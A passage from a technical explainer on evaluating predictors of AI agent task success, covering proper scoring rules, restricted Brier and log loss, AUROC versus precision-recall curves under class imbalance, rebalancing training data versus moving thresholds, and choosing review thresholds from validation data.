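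Flores and colleagues credit the integral to a 1966 paper by Shuford and two co-authors. According to *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025), Schervish later showed that every proper scoring rule is a mixture of this kind. The 2025 paper instead fixes the cost ratio and averages over possible base rates, which suits a team that knows its costs but not how often its agent will fail.

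Splitting the running example's two scores by cost ratio shows which users they represent.

| Cost of a missed failure | Share of Brier score | Share of log loss |
|---|---|---|
| More than 20 reviews | 3% | 17% |
| 5 to 20 reviews | 18% | 25% |
| 1 to 5 reviews | 80% | 58% |

These weights also explain why the two scores disagreed about the faulty predictors. Changing 0.99 to 0.9999 hurts only users with cost ratios between 0.0001 and 0.01, and changing 0.60 to 0.70 hurts only those with cost ratios between 0.3 and 0.4. Log loss gives the lower range about ten times as much weight as the higher one, while the Brier score does the opposite.

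The statistician David Hand published a similar interpretation of AUROC in 2009. For a calibrated predictor, AUROC depends on the average regret over cost ratios drawn from the predictor's own failure probabilities. Half of the tasks in the running example have a predicted failure chance of 0.01, so half of the weight falls on users for whom a missed failure is as bad as 100 reviews. Nobody chose that weight, and another predictor tested on the same tasks would produce a different one. Hand objected that the seriousness assigned to each mistake therefore depends on the predictor.

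### The dispute over implausible costs

Averaging over all costs is a problem if most of them are unrealistic. Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers (2017), in *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests*, imagine surgeons deciding whether to remove a patient's lymph nodes. The cancer has spread to the nodes in 20% of patients. Missing the spread is very dangerous, while removing healthy nodes does relatively little harm, so the surgeons would operate on anyone with at least a 5% chance of spread. They can choose between two tests.

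| | Sensitive test | Specific test |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers caught | 95% | 50% |
| False alarms among other patients | 50% | 5% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| Net benefit at 5% (higher is better) | 0.169 | 0.098 |
| Net benefit at 20% | 0.090 | 0.090 |

The specific test, which misses half of the cancers, has a clearly better Brier score. Operating on nobody also scores better (0.20) than operating on everybody (0.80), although operating on everybody is much better for these patients. These scores treat each test result as a probability of 0 or 1. Replacing 0 and 1 with the actual chance of cancer after each result narrows the gap between the tests, but the specific test still scores better (0.117 against 0.139).

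The sensitive test is better when the cost ratio is below 0.2, and the specific test is better when it is above 0.2. Since 80% of the range from 0 to 1 lies above 0.2, the Brier score mostly reflects the priorities of people who care much less about a missed cancer than these surgeons do. A team whose agent can delete customer data is in a similar position to the surgeons, and nearly all of the Brier score's weight would fall on cost ratios that don't apply to the team.

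*On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (Hoessly, 2026) gives an example in which an event has a 10% chance of happening, one model predicts 0% and another predicts 25%. Their expected Brier scores are 0.100 and 0.1125, so the first model has the better (lower) score. Suppose the event is a task failing, and missing a failure is as bad as doing 12 reviews. The user should then review the task, but only the second model's forecast would lead to that decision. Hoessly defends the Brier score as a measure of how close forecasts are to the true risks, and recommends reporting a measure of usefulness alongside it.

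Assel and colleagues have themselves used the Brier score to compare versions of a model early in development, but they object to using it to decide whether doctors should adopt a test or which of two tests to choose. Assel and Vickers (2025) later made the same objection to F1 in *The F score ranks diagnostic tests and prediction models inconsistently*.

Flores and colleagues accept that the full range of costs is often too wide, but they keep the averaging and restrict the range. They ask users for the lowest and highest plausible cost ratios, a and b, and average regret only between them. The calculation needs no integration. The developer moves any p outside the range from 1 − b to 1 − a to the nearest end of that range, and does the same to the outcomes:

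average regret = [mean of (y − clipped p)² − mean of (y − clipped y)²] / [2(b − a)]

Suppose a missed failure costs the same as 5 to 20 reviews, so the cost ratio lies between 0.05 and 0.20. Every p below 0.80 then becomes 0.80, and every p above 0.95 becomes 0.95. In the running example, the two means are 0.0760 and 0.0663, and the average regret is 0.0325 missed failures per task. Changing 0.99 to 0.9999 or 0.60 to 0.70 leaves this score unchanged, because neither change would alter these users' decisions. The restricted score is therefore still proper but no longer strictly proper.

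Log loss has an equivalent version, which divides by the log odds of b minus the log odds of a. The main text's formulas for these scores need correcting before they are implemented, because the Brier formula again lacks the 2 and the log loss formula lacks a minus sign.

Flores and colleagues applied the restricted Brier score to the surgeons' two tests, with cost ratios from 5% to 20%. The sensitive test scored 0.12 and the specific test 0.18, so the restricted score ranks the tests as the surgeons do. The figures for the two tests are easy to confirm by hand, but some other rows of the reproduction are less reliable. For example, Flores and colleagues report an ordinary Brier score of 0.17 for the well-calibrated model, whereas Assel and colleagues report 0.139.

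A second example uses real data on breast cancer. Doctors disagree about how high a woman's risk should be before they offer the preventive drug tamoxifen, and recommended thresholds range from 1.66% to 3%. Flores and colleagues trained two versions of a decision-tree model, one focused on a threshold of 2%. The focused version had a worse log loss over the full range of thresholds (0.193 against 0.155) but a better one within the recommended range (0.0123 against 0.0153). Choosing by ordinary log loss would have meant rejecting the model better suited to this decision.

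The restricted scores are a good answer to the objection as Assel and colleagues put it, but averaging requires an assumption about how costs vary between users. Millard and colleagues show that net benefit and the Brier score's regret always choose the same predictor at any single cost ratio, because

net benefit = (1 − b₀) − regret / (1 − c)

where b₀ is the base rate of success. Averages can disagree, because net benefit holds the extra cost of a missed failure constant across users, while the Brier score holds the sum of the two error costs constant. In the terms used here, the Brier score assumes that every user loses the same L and that only the price of a review differs. Millard and colleagues work through several medical examples and find that neither assumption holds in general.

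For AI agents, it often seems more realistic to assume that each review takes a fixed amount of effort while the damage varies. An engineer may need the same ten minutes to check a change to a test page as a change to a payment system. In that case, the average should give more weight to regret at low cost ratios than the Brier score does, even within a restricted range. A team that already knows its cost ratio can compare total costs at that ratio instead of averaging.

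### When the simple rule runs out

**Unknown costs.** Few teams can state the cost of a missed failure, but they may be able to say how many tasks they would review to catch one. That number is L/C. Medical researchers ask a similar question. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* explains that a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20% is treating a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy.

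People will give different answers. Van Calster and colleagues report that clinicians from several countries gave thresholds for advanced ovarian surgery ranging from 5% to 40%. A wide range does not always matter. In the running example, the user should flag the same 200 tasks for any L between 5 and 20 reviews. But a user who believes L is 24 when it is really 12 would also review the 300 tasks at p = 0.95, raising the total loss from the equivalent of 440 reviews to 560.

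*A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) suggests combining two predictors when each has the lower loss over part of the plausible range of cost ratios, and using each one in the part where its loss is lower.

**Fixed review capacity.** The rule treats each task separately, which is impossible if the reviewers have time for only 100 tasks. They should then take the 100 with the lowest p, and the total cost is

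100C + L × (100 − failures caught)

where the second 100 is the number of failures in the example. Only the number of failures caught depends on the predictor. Flores and colleagues point out that precision, recall and net benefit therefore all rank predictors in the same order when the number of flags is fixed.

We can still use costs to check whether the review capacity is right. With L = 12, raising it from 100 to 200 reviews is worthwhile but going further is not, so a team that can do more than 200 should use the spare time for other work.

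When costs differ between tasks, the user should flag task i if the expected loss from failure, (1 − pᵢ)Lᵢ, is greater than the cost of review, Cᵢ. A database migration with p = 0.99 is worth reviewing if a failure would cost as much as 500 reviews, because the expected loss equals the cost of 5 reviews. A draft summary with p = 0.60 isn't worth reviewing if a failure would cost only as much as 2 reviews, because the expected loss is 0.8 of the cost of a review. No single threshold on p can produce both decisions. When review capacity is also limited, reviewers should start with the tasks that have the largest expected loss per hour of review, which may not be the tasks most likely to fail.

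Elkan illustrates the point with credit card fraud. In his example, approving a fraudulent purchase costs the bank the full amount, and approving a legitimate one earns it 2% of that amount. Refusing a fraudulent purchase is worth $20, and refusing a legitimate one costs $20 because it annoys the customer. On these figures, the bank should refuse a $100 purchase when the chance of fraud is above about 15%, and a $1,000 purchase when it is above about 4%.

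A team rarely knows in advance how much damage an agent's failure would do, whereas the bank knows the size of each purchase. *How to deal with the case when one class is rare?* (Elkan, 2001) describes work with Bianca Zadrozny on the harder case where developers must estimate both the probability and the cost for each new example. For an agent, the team would need to record how much damage past failures did as well as how often they happened.

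## Does class imbalance favour precision-recall over ROC curves?

AUROC and AUPRC emphasise different parts of the ranking, and the better choice depends on how people will use the predictor. The common machine learning advice to prefer AUPRC when one class is rare is wrong as a general rule. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that make this claim, 167 of them without citing a source.

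### What the base rate can and cannot change

Precision depends on the two rates on the ROC plot, the true positive rate (TPR, another name for recall) and the false positive rate (FPR), and on π, the share of cases in the positive class:

precision = π × TPR / [π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR]

A change in the base rate therefore moves the precision-recall curve but not the ROC curve. However, it can't reverse the order of two predictors if one is better at every level of recall. Suppose both have the same recall on the same test set, and so catch the same number of failures. The one with fewer false alarms then has both the lower FPR and the higher precision. Davis and Goadrich use this argument to prove that, for any mix of successes and failures, one predictor's ROC curve is never below another's if and only if its precision-recall curve is never below the other's.

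The two areas can therefore rank two classifiers differently only if the classifiers' curves cross, but the gap can then be large. In an example from Davis and Goadrich with 20 positives and 2,000 negatives, one classifier puts more than half of the positives near the top of its ranking and has an AUROC of 0.813 and an AUPRC of 0.514. The other has a higher AUROC, 0.875, but an AUPRC of only 0.038.

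### The case for precision-recall

Saito and Rehmsmeier argue that ROC plots make it easy to overlook false alarms when negatives are common. They simulated classifiers on 1,000 positives with either 1,000 or 10,000 negatives, and the ROC plots looked the same in both cases. At one point on a ROC curve, a classifier found half of the positives with a false positive rate of 0.16. On the balanced data, this meant 500 correct detections and 160 false alarms, for a precision of 0.76. The imbalanced data had 1,600 false alarms at the same point, which lowered precision to 0.24.

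They also re-tested five programs that look for microRNA genes, which produce small regulatory molecules. One test used 111 known microRNA genes and 13,444 other candidates from a worm genome.

| Program | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
| RNAmicro | 0.886 | 0.054 |
| MiRFinder | 0.772 | 0.106 |
| Random ranking | 0.500 | 0.008 |

RNAmicro has the best AUROC of the five, but MiRFinder does better among the top-ranked candidates, where it finds about a quarter of the genes at a precision of about 0.25. A biologist who can test only a hundred or so candidates in the laboratory would do better with MiRFinder.

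These results are good reasons to look at precision when somebody has to act on each flagged case, but they are weaker evidence that imbalance calls for AUPRC. Two of the simulated classifiers had the same AUROC, 0.8, but one ranked more positives at the very top. That classifier had the higher AUPRC on both the balanced and the imbalanced data, so imbalance doesn't explain why it scored higher.

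### How AUPRC weights mistakes

McDermott and colleagues show where the preference does come from. Take the score of each positive case in turn as the threshold t, and average over all the positive cases:

AUROC = 1 − mean of FPR(t)

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − π) × mean of [FPR(t) / share of cases scored above t]

AUROC gives the false positive rate the same weight at every threshold. AUPRC divides that rate by the share of cases above the threshold, so false alarms near the top of the ranking count more. In the running example, with failure as the positive class, the weight is 1/0.05 = 20 when the user flags 50 of the 1,000 tasks, 5 for 200 tasks, and 2 for 500.

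Correcting a mistake near the top of a ranking can raise average precision much more than correcting one further down, while AUROC rises equally in both cases. Suppose a predictor ranks 1,000 tasks without ties, 100 of them failures, and wrongly puts a success first and a failure second. Swapping them raises the failure's precision from 1/2 to 1, which adds 0.005 to average precision. If the 95th failure is in position 501, just below a success, swapping those two adds only 0.0000038, about 1,300 times less. Each swap raises AUROC by 1/90,000 because it corrects one of the 90,000 pairs of a success and a failure.

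Correcting the higher of two such mistakes raises AUPRC more when precision falls steadily down the list, as it roughly does for a good predictor. McDermott and colleagues state as a theorem that it always does, which is slightly too strong. The gain is proportional to the failure's new precision divided by its old position, so correcting the lower mistake can add more if the top of the list is mostly false alarms. For example, if a list has four successes, then four failures, a success and a failure, correcting the lower mistake adds 0.011 to average precision and correcting the upper one adds 0.010.

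McDermott and colleagues recommend AUPRC when false alarms are the worse mistake, as when chemists choose a few molecules for expensive experiments. They recommend AUROC when missed cases are the worse mistake, as in cancer screening, because the user will set a threshold that flags many cases, and mistakes at the top of the ranking won't affect decisions. AUROC gives more weight to the lower part of the ranking than AUPRC does, but it doesn't favour that part over the top.

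They also recommend AUROC when nobody yet knows how the predictor will be used, since it weights every correction equally. This is a reasonable default, but AUROC still implies a set of misclassification costs that nobody chose, as Hand's objection in the previous section showed.

Van Calster and colleagues see "no grounds to call AUROC misleading" when one outcome is rare. In their view, AUROC measures only discrimination, which is how well the probabilities separate the two outcomes, and should not be expected to show whether a model is useful. They argue that AUPRC mixes discrimination with usefulness, because leaving out the true negatives implies an unstated assumption about how much each kind of error matters. They prefer to report AUROC for discrimination and net benefit for usefulness.

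This is a strong argument against AUPRC as a single score, but a weaker one against the precision-recall curve itself. The curve still determines all four counts, and a team with a known review budget can read the relevant point off it.

### Kinds of work with different failure rates

AUPRC's emphasis on the top of the ranking can also favour one group of cases over another. McDermott and colleagues consider two groups, one with far fewer positives. If the scores are calibrated in that group, most of its cases have low scores. As its positive rate approaches zero, the single correction that most improves AUPRC is almost certain to be within the other group.

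To test this, they simulated two groups of equal size with positive rates of 5% and 1%. At each step they shuffled the ranking slightly in 15 random ways and kept the best version. Choosing by AUROC improved the ranking within both groups, while choosing by AUPRC improved it for the 5% group and made it worse for the 1% group.

The evidence from real data is less clear. On four public datasets, grouped by sex and by race, results were mixed where the groups had similar positive rates. AUPRC's bias grew with the difference in rates (rank correlation 0.905), but there were only eight comparisons.

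The same problem could arise with agents, since they fail far more often at some kinds of work than at others. A developer who compares predictors by their failure AUPRC on all tasks pooled could choose one that ranks the failure-prone work well but misses failures in the rest. Scoring each kind of work separately would reveal this.

### Precision-recall-gain curves

Flach and Kull, in *Precision-Recall-Gain Curves*, propose to keep precision and recall but change the scales. Their main objection to AUPRC is that it takes an ordinary average of precision values, whereas F1 combines precision and recall with a harmonic mean. They replace precision with

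precision gain = (precision − π) / [(1 − π) × precision]

and define recall gain in the same way. The curve plots one against the other and leaves out negative values. Straight lines between points are now correct, a random ranking has a precision gain of zero at any base rate, and the area is directly related to an average F1 score (also rescaled). Williams shows that precision gain equals 1 − FPR/TPR, so the base rate drops out. Recall gain still depends on it.

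The new curve solves the technical problems, but the choice of positive class matters as much as before. In the running example, the area is 0.955 for failures and 0.545 for successes, so the success curve now has the lower area. With failure as the positive class, recalls between 0.1 and 0.2 take up 56% of the horizontal axis, which is little help to a team that wants to catch most failures. With success as the positive class, the curve leaves out every threshold with a success recall below 0.9, including the one that flags 200 tasks, which had the lowest total cost in the previous section when a missed failure cost as much as 12 reviews. The method best suits people who want a high F1 score.

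### When success is the common outcome

The usual advice to prefer precision-recall curves for imbalanced classes assumes that the positive class is rare. When success is the positive class and most cases succeed, AUPRC can vary only within a narrow range.

The formula from McDermott and colleagues shows why, because it multiplies the weighted mistakes by 1 − π, the share of negatives. With success as the positive class, this factor is 0.1 in the running example, so AUPRC is 1 − 0.1 × 0.206 = 0.979. If the success rate were 0.97, the factor would be 0.03. With failure as the positive class, the factor is 0.9, so AUPRC can vary more, but it depends heavily on the tasks the predictor ranks as most likely to fail.

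Suppose the team is choosing between the predictor in the running example (A) and a new one (B) that sorts the same 1,000 tasks into only two groups. B gives a p of 0.54 to 200 tasks, of which 92 fail, and a p of 0.99 to the other 800, of which 8 fail. Like A, B is perfectly calibrated. If the review budget covers only part of a group, the team picks tasks from that group at random.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
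| AUROC | 0.894 | 0.900 |
| Success AUPRC | 0.979 | 0.979 |
| Failure AUPRC | 0.554 | 0.431 |
| Failures caught with 50 reviews | 40 | 23 |
| Failures caught with 100 reviews | 60 | 46 |
| Failures caught with 200 reviews | 80 | 92 |
| Failures caught with 500 reviews | 95 | 95 |

Success AUPRC doesn't separate the two predictors. Failure AUPRC clearly favours A, while AUROC slightly favours B. A is better for a team that can do up to about 150 reviews, and B is better for a team that can do between about 150 and 500.

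The better classifier also depends on how bad a missed failure is compared with a review. If a missed failure is as bad as 2 reviews, the lowest achievable total is equivalent to 170 reviews with A and 200 with B. If it is as bad as 12 reviews, the totals are 440 and 296. Failures are equally rare in both cases, so the team can't use rarity to decide which curve's area to trust.

### How often the two areas disagree

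In practice, AUROC and AUPRC usually rank predictors in a similar order. *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (Bouchard and Chauhan, 2026) tested many ways of scoring how likely it was that an agent's completed run had succeeded. Some scores used the probabilities of the agent's words, some measured whether repeated runs agreed, and others came from asking the model to judge its own work. Across 20 combinations of a model and a set of tasks, the median rank correlation between AUROC and AUPRC was 0.94.

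This is reassuring, but it may not hold for strong agents. Success was the positive class, and it was the less common outcome in 11 of the 20 combinations. Success rates ranged from 5% to 80%, so no combination reached 90% or more, where success AUPRC has the narrowest range.

A high correlation is also easier to get when the scores differ widely in quality. For one model on a set of airline customer-service tasks, the scores' AUROC ranged from below 0.35 to 0.87. A score that is worse than guessing will rank below a good one by either measure, but a developer usually has to choose between the best few. For gpt-oss-20b on the same tasks, the score with the highest AUROC checks whether repeated runs use the same set of tools. The score with the highest AUPRC also compares how often the runs use each tool, but its AUPRC was only 0.80, against 0.79 for the other.

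Flach and Kull measured this problem on a larger scale by comparing 30 models on each of 886 classification tasks, with the rarer class as positive. The rank correlation between AUROC and AUPRC was 0.95, but different models had the highest AUROC and the highest AUPRC in 29% of the tasks. In some of these tasks, the two models may have been almost equally good.

### How to tell whether the choice matters

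A comparison of the two predictors can start with their curves for the same held-out tasks, with failure as the positive class. If the curves don't cross, both areas favour the same predictor, so the choice between the areas depends on which is less affected by chance. To test this, Beam (2023), in *Resolving power*, simulated classifiers of slightly different quality on 10,000 cases. After conversion to a common scale, AUPRC was usually about 10% less precise than AUROC, and about 30% less precise for poor classifiers with very rare positives. AUPRC did better only for excellent classifiers, with an AUROC of 0.95, when positives made up 20% of cases or fewer.

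Beam improved the simulated classifiers by raising the scores of all positive cases by the same amount. In that simulation, the true curves of better and worse classifiers never cross, so the results don't show whether to use the area under the ROC curve or the precision-recall curve when classifiers' curves cross.

If the curves cross, a team can choose a classifier without using either area, by comparing the number of reviews at the crossing with the number it can do. In the example above, the curves cross at about 154 reviews, so a team that can do only 50 should choose A, and one that can do 200 should choose B. If the number of reviews isn't fixed but the costs are known, the team can compare total costs instead.

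Curves from small test sets often cross by chance, so the difference also needs a margin of error. A simple method is to draw about 1,000 random samples of tasks from the test set, with replacement, and count how many more failures one predictor catches than the other on each sample. If the predictor that catches more failures often changes between samples, the test set is too small to choose between them.

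Bouchard and Chauhan used this kind of paired resampling to compare AUROCs on the 50 airline tasks. The best score based on repeated runs had a higher AUROC than the best score based on the model's own judgement for all five models, but the difference was clearly larger than chance for only one model.

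## Rebalancing the training data or moving the threshold

A developer whose success predictor flags too few failures can raise the threshold or change the training data so that failures are no longer rare. Many practitioners change the data because they assume the threshold must be 0.5. At 0.5, the predictor in the running example catches only 40 of the 100 failures, and it might catch none if failures were rarer. *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* (van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues, 2022) reports simulations in which 1% of cases had the outcome of interest. With a threshold of 0.5, logistic regression models detected a median of 0% of the cases with that outcome.

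### Four ways to rebalance

Suppose the training data contain 900 successes and 100 failures. Undersampling discards 800 successes at random. Oversampling copies randomly chosen failures until there are 900. SMOTE (synthetic minority oversampling technique) also adds 800 failures, but they are new examples rather than copies. To make each one, it picks a real failure, finds the five most similar failures, chooses one of those at random, and places the new example at a random point on the line between the two. If the inputs are embeddings of task descriptions, that point may not match any task a person could write.

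Class weights change the training objective, not the data. With 900 successes and 100 failures, the usual setting makes an error on a failure count 900/100 = 9 times as much as an error on a success.

### What equal classes do to the odds

Of the 300 tasks at p = 0.95, 285 succeed and 15 fail. If undersampling keeps one success in nine, about 31.7 successes remain beside the 15 failures, so 68% of the tasks are now successes. Using each failure nine times instead gives 285 successes and 135 failures, so successes again make up 68%. A classifier that learns either dataset perfectly will therefore predict 0.68 for these tasks instead of 0.95.

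In general, training on equal numbers of successes and failures multiplies the predicted odds of success, p / (1 − p), by (1 − b)/b, where b is the real base rate of success. With b = 0.9, it divides the odds by 9.

| Original p | Rebalanced p | Tasks | Fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.917 | 500 | 5 |
| 0.95 | 0.679 | 300 | 15 |
| 0.80 | 0.308 | 100 | 20 |
| 0.60 | 0.143 | 50 | 20 |
| 0.20 | 0.027 | 50 | 40 |

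The order of the groups is the same, so the AUROC is still 0.894, but the probabilities are much worse. Log loss rises from 0.196 to 0.383, which is higher than the constant forecast's 0.325, and the Brier score rises from 0.055 to 0.116. A manager who added up 1 − p would expect 299 failures instead of 100.

Rebalancing turns an original p of 0.9 into 0.5, so a threshold of 0.5 on the rebalanced predictor flags the same 200 tasks as a threshold of 0.9 on the original. Rebalancing looks like an improvement only when the original predictor is also cut at 0.5. It also implicitly weights errors the same way as balanced accuracy, which here counts a missed failure as much as nine false alarms.

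Rebalancing can badly mislead users with other costs. If a missed failure costs as much as 4 reviews, the threshold should be 0.75. With the original probabilities, the user reviews 100 tasks and the total cost is 260. With the rebalanced probabilities and the same threshold, the user reviews 500 tasks and the total cost is 520, which is more than the 400 it would cost to accept everything.

The shift is easy to undo. If p′ is the rebalanced prediction, then

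p = b p′ / [b p′ + (1 − b)(1 − p′)]

which turns 0.679 back into 0.95. If successes make up a share t of the training data instead of half, the original odds are the new odds × [b/(1 − b)] × [(1 − t)/t]. Piccininni, Wechsung and colleagues, in *Understanding random resampling techniques for class imbalance correction*, tested a correction for this shift in simulations and on data from a large stroke trial. It left the AUROC the same and generally improved calibration.

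The formula assumes that the classifier learned its training data perfectly, which real classifiers don't do, and SMOTE also changes what failures look like. It is therefore safer to fit Platt scaling on held-out tasks with the original mix of outcomes. The fitted intercept then replaces the ln 9 (about 2.2) that the formula adds to the log odds when b = 0.9.

### The evidence against rebalancing

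Van den Goorbergh and colleagues simulated 24 situations, with 2,500 or 5,000 training cases, 3 to 24 predictors, and an outcome that occurred in 30%, 10% or 1% of cases. In each, they trained logistic regressions 2,000 times, with and without undersampling, oversampling and SMOTE. None of these methods raised the median AUROC in any situation. Undersampling often lowered it, particularly when the outcome was rare and the training set small.

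They also measured the calibration intercept, the amount to add to the predicted log odds of the rare outcome to make them right on average. The formula above predicts their results closely.

| Share with the outcome | Intercept the formula predicts | Median intercepts after rebalancing |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | −0.85 | −0.7 or lower |
| 10% | −2.20 | −2.1 or lower |
| 1% | −4.60 | −4.5 or lower |

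Refitting the intercept on the original training data brought it back to nearly zero, except for an unpenalised model with 24 predictors that had about 25 cases of each outcome after undersampling. SMOTE, and to a lesser extent oversampling, also made the predictions too extreme, which a new intercept can't correct.

The same researchers then predicted cancer in 3,369 women with ovarian tumours, of which 20% were malignant. At a threshold of 0.5, the logistic regression trained without rebalancing identified 31% of the cancers and correctly classified 96% of the other women. Either rebalancing the data or lowering the threshold to 19.2%, the share of cancers in the training set, raised the proportion of cancers identified to between 69% and 75% but reduced the proportion of other women correctly classified to between 74% and 78%. The AUROC was 0.79 to 0.80 throughout. Using the rebalanced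 models to treat women with a predicted risk above 30% would have had a lower net benefit than treating nobody.

*The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models* (Carriero, Luijken and colleagues, 2024) extended the simulations to six algorithms, including support vector machines, random forests and XGBoost (the last two combine many decision trees). When 20% of cases had the outcome, the four algorithms without built-in rebalancing had Brier scores of 0.12. Undersampling raised most of them to about 0.20, slightly worse than predicting zero risk for everyone.

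Their results for ranking are more favourable to rebalancing. When only 2% of cases had the outcome, every correction for imbalance improved the AUROC of support vector machines and random forests but made XGBoost worse. After recalibration, undersampling sometimes made support vector machines and random forests slightly better overall. But in a test on real intensive-care records, only support vector machines improved, and the best ranking came from a random forest trained on the original data.

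*Tipping the Balance* (Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test on real data, covering ten clinical datasets and 605,842 patients. Rebalancing lowered the median AUROC by 0.002 to 0.01 and raised the median Brier score by 0.029 to 0.080. In the sepsis dataset, 92.6% of patients survived, which is close to the base rate of the running example. The AUROC there was 0.70 with every method, but rebalancing raised the Brier score from 0.067 to about 0.225. Forecasting a 92.6% chance of survival for every patient would have scored 0.069. Andersen and colleagues rebalanced only to equal classes and did not fully test recalibration, which may reverse much of the damage, so their results are a reason not to use rebalanced probabilities uncorrected.

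### Strong and weak learners

Many papers report that rebalancing works, even though it does so little for the ranking. Elor and Averbuch-Elor (2022) offer a good explanation in *To SMOTE, or not to SMOTE?* They tested five oversampling methods with seven classifiers on 73 datasets. The table gives some of their F1 scores for the rare class. CatBoost, like XGBoost, is a strong method that combines many trees.

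| Classifier | Original data, cut at 0.5 | Original data, tuned threshold | SMOTE, cut at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | 0.444 | 0.532 | 0.529 |
| XGBoost | 0.436 | 0.515 | 0.513 |
| Single decision tree | 0.443 | 0.471 | 0.462 |
| Simple neural network | 0.188 | 0.303 | 0.411 |

Studies that keep the threshold at 0.5 compare the first column with the last, and SMOTE always does better in that comparison. Tuning the threshold works about as well as SMOTE for the first three classifiers and needs only one trained model.

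SMOTE did improve the neural network's ranking, raising its AUROC from 0.673 to 0.804, and the single tree's AUROC rose slightly, from 0.790 to 0.808. CatBoost's AUROC went from 0.889 to 0.887, and its log loss rose from 0.170 to 0.180. No weaker classifier with oversampling matched CatBoost without it, so a developer with a weak classifier may gain more by replacing it than by rebalancing the data.

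Elor and Averbuch-Elor also found that SMOTE's measured benefit depends on the data used to choose its settings. When they picked the settings that did best on the test data, as some earlier studies had, SMOTE and its variants appeared to help every classifier. With settings chosen on separate validation data, the gain disappeared for XGBoost and CatBoost.

*Benchmark of Data Preprocessing Methods for Imbalanced Classification* (Haluška, Brabec and Komárek, 2023) has a similar problem. It reports that some rebalancing method usually beats leaving the data unchanged, although many of the methods did worse. But it compares 81 configurations of 16 methods with a single baseline, and the best of 81 will often win partly by luck.

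### The best case for rebalancing

Rebalancing is most promising when failures are extremely rare. Sakho, Malherbe and Scornet (2024), in *Do we need rebalancing strategies?*, trained random forests on 13 datasets and found that leaving the data alone gave the best AUPRC on 11 of them. They then deleted most of the rare cases from some datasets. One of these kept about 40 rare cases, or 1% of the total, and AUPRC on it was 0.198 with the data left alone, 0.224 with SMOTE, and 0.269 with their own new method.

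The new method addresses a proven weakness in SMOTE. With SMOTE's default setting, its synthetic examples get closer to the real ones as the number of rare cases grows, so it ends up doing much the same as copying. The new method draws examples from a bell-shaped distribution around a real case and its neighbours, which spreads them in every direction. Over the six datasets where at least one rebalancing method clearly helped, the new method averaged 0.409, against 0.388 for the original data, 0.391 for SMOTE and 0.354 for undersampling. These averages overstate the benefit of rebalancing because they leave out all the datasets where it didn't clearly help.

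*When Does Synthetic Data Augmentation Improve Score-Based Imbalanced Classification?* (Ma, Lyu and Zhang, 2026) explains when such gains are possible. If the model can represent the true probabilities, training on the original data already moves it towards the best possible ranking. Synthetic failures can then only reduce the noise from a small sample, and they add errors if they don't resemble real failures.

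If the model is too simple to represent the true probabilities, the proportion of failures in the training data affects which approximation it learns. Suppose 1% of tasks fail. A task that would have a 90% chance of failure if failures and successes were equally common has an 8% chance, and one that would have a 99% chance has a 50% chance. The true probabilities stay near zero for most tasks and then rise steeply for the riskiest ones. With balanced data the curve rises more gradually, so a limited model may fit it better and rank the tasks more accurately. Ma and colleagues prove that synthetic data can improve AUROC and AUPRC in this case, provided that the imbalance is severe, the model can fit the balanced curve well, and the synthetic failures are realistic.

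They suggest that van den Goorbergh and colleagues saw no gain because logistic regression is too inflexible to benefit. This can't explain the simulations, where the data came from a logistic model. There the theory predicts no gain because the classifier had exactly the right form.

Guéneau, Celisse and Delange (2026), in *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification*, agree that changing the class proportions alone leaves the ideal ranking unchanged. They show that adding examples only near the chosen threshold can change it, and this approach beat methods like SMOTE in their experiments on artificial data.

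It is unclear which case applies to success predictors. These studies mostly use tables with a modest number of columns, and Carriero and colleagues simulated only 8 or 16 inputs. A linear classifier trained on a language model's activations may have thousands of inputs and only a few dozen failures. Such a classifier could easily be both misspecified and short of data, so rebalancing is worth testing.

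There are also practical reasons to rebalance. Some classifiers output only a label, so there is no threshold to move. Elor and Averbuch-Elor recommend oversampling in that case, and simply copying the rare cases is enough for a strong classifier. Undersampling also saves computation. In one of Sakho and colleagues' timings, it cut preparation and training from 6.0 seconds to 1.7, while the slowest synthetic method took 306 seconds. A developer with 100,000 recorded agent runs and 3,000 failures could train on 6,000 runs and correct the odds afterwards. Claude Opus 5 failed 15 tasks on SWE-bench Verified, so undersampling would leave 30 tasks, far too few to train on.

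### A comparison that would settle it

The developer should train both versions on the same tasks, rebalancing only the training portion. Recalibrating both on the same held-out tasks, without rebalancing those tasks, removes the shift in the odds. The developer should then choose the best threshold for each version, given the user's costs or review budget. The rebalancing method's settings must also come from validation data. The final test set should have the same mix of outcomes as the tasks the predictor will be used on.

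If the two versions then have similar log loss and catch similar numbers of failures for the same number of reviews, rebalancing hasn't helped, and somebody could forget to correct for it. If the rebalanced version catches more failures, and still does when the developer resamples the test tasks, it ranks tasks better in the range that matters to the user.

A higher AUROC alone wouldn't be enough to justify rebalancing. In one of Andersen and colleagues' datasets, on low blood sugar in intensive care, undersampling raised a random forest's AUROC from 0.88 to 0.91 but lowered its AUPRC from 0.22 to 0.19. A hospital that could check only the few patients at highest risk might have been better off with the original model.

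## Choosing the operating point from validation data

A team that knows the cost of a review and of a missed failure can calculate its threshold directly. Many teams know less but have a target to meet. They may have promised a customer that 97.5% of accepted tasks will be correct, have time for only 100 reviews, or have a manager who wants the highest F1. Such a team can try several thresholds on validation data (past tasks with known outcomes, not used in training) and keep one that meets its target. Every target implies a cost for missed failures, which the team should work out before adopting the target.

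### Targets for precision, recall and reviews

Suppose the team wants at least 97.5% of accepted tasks to succeed. In the running example, a threshold of 0.7 accepts 900 tasks, of which 860 succeed (95.6%), so it misses the target. A threshold of 0.9 accepts 800 tasks, of which 780 succeed (97.5%), so it meets the target.

That threshold makes sense only if a missed failure is as bad as 5 to 20 reviews, since catching one failure takes 5 reviews at p = 0.80 and 20 at p = 0.95.

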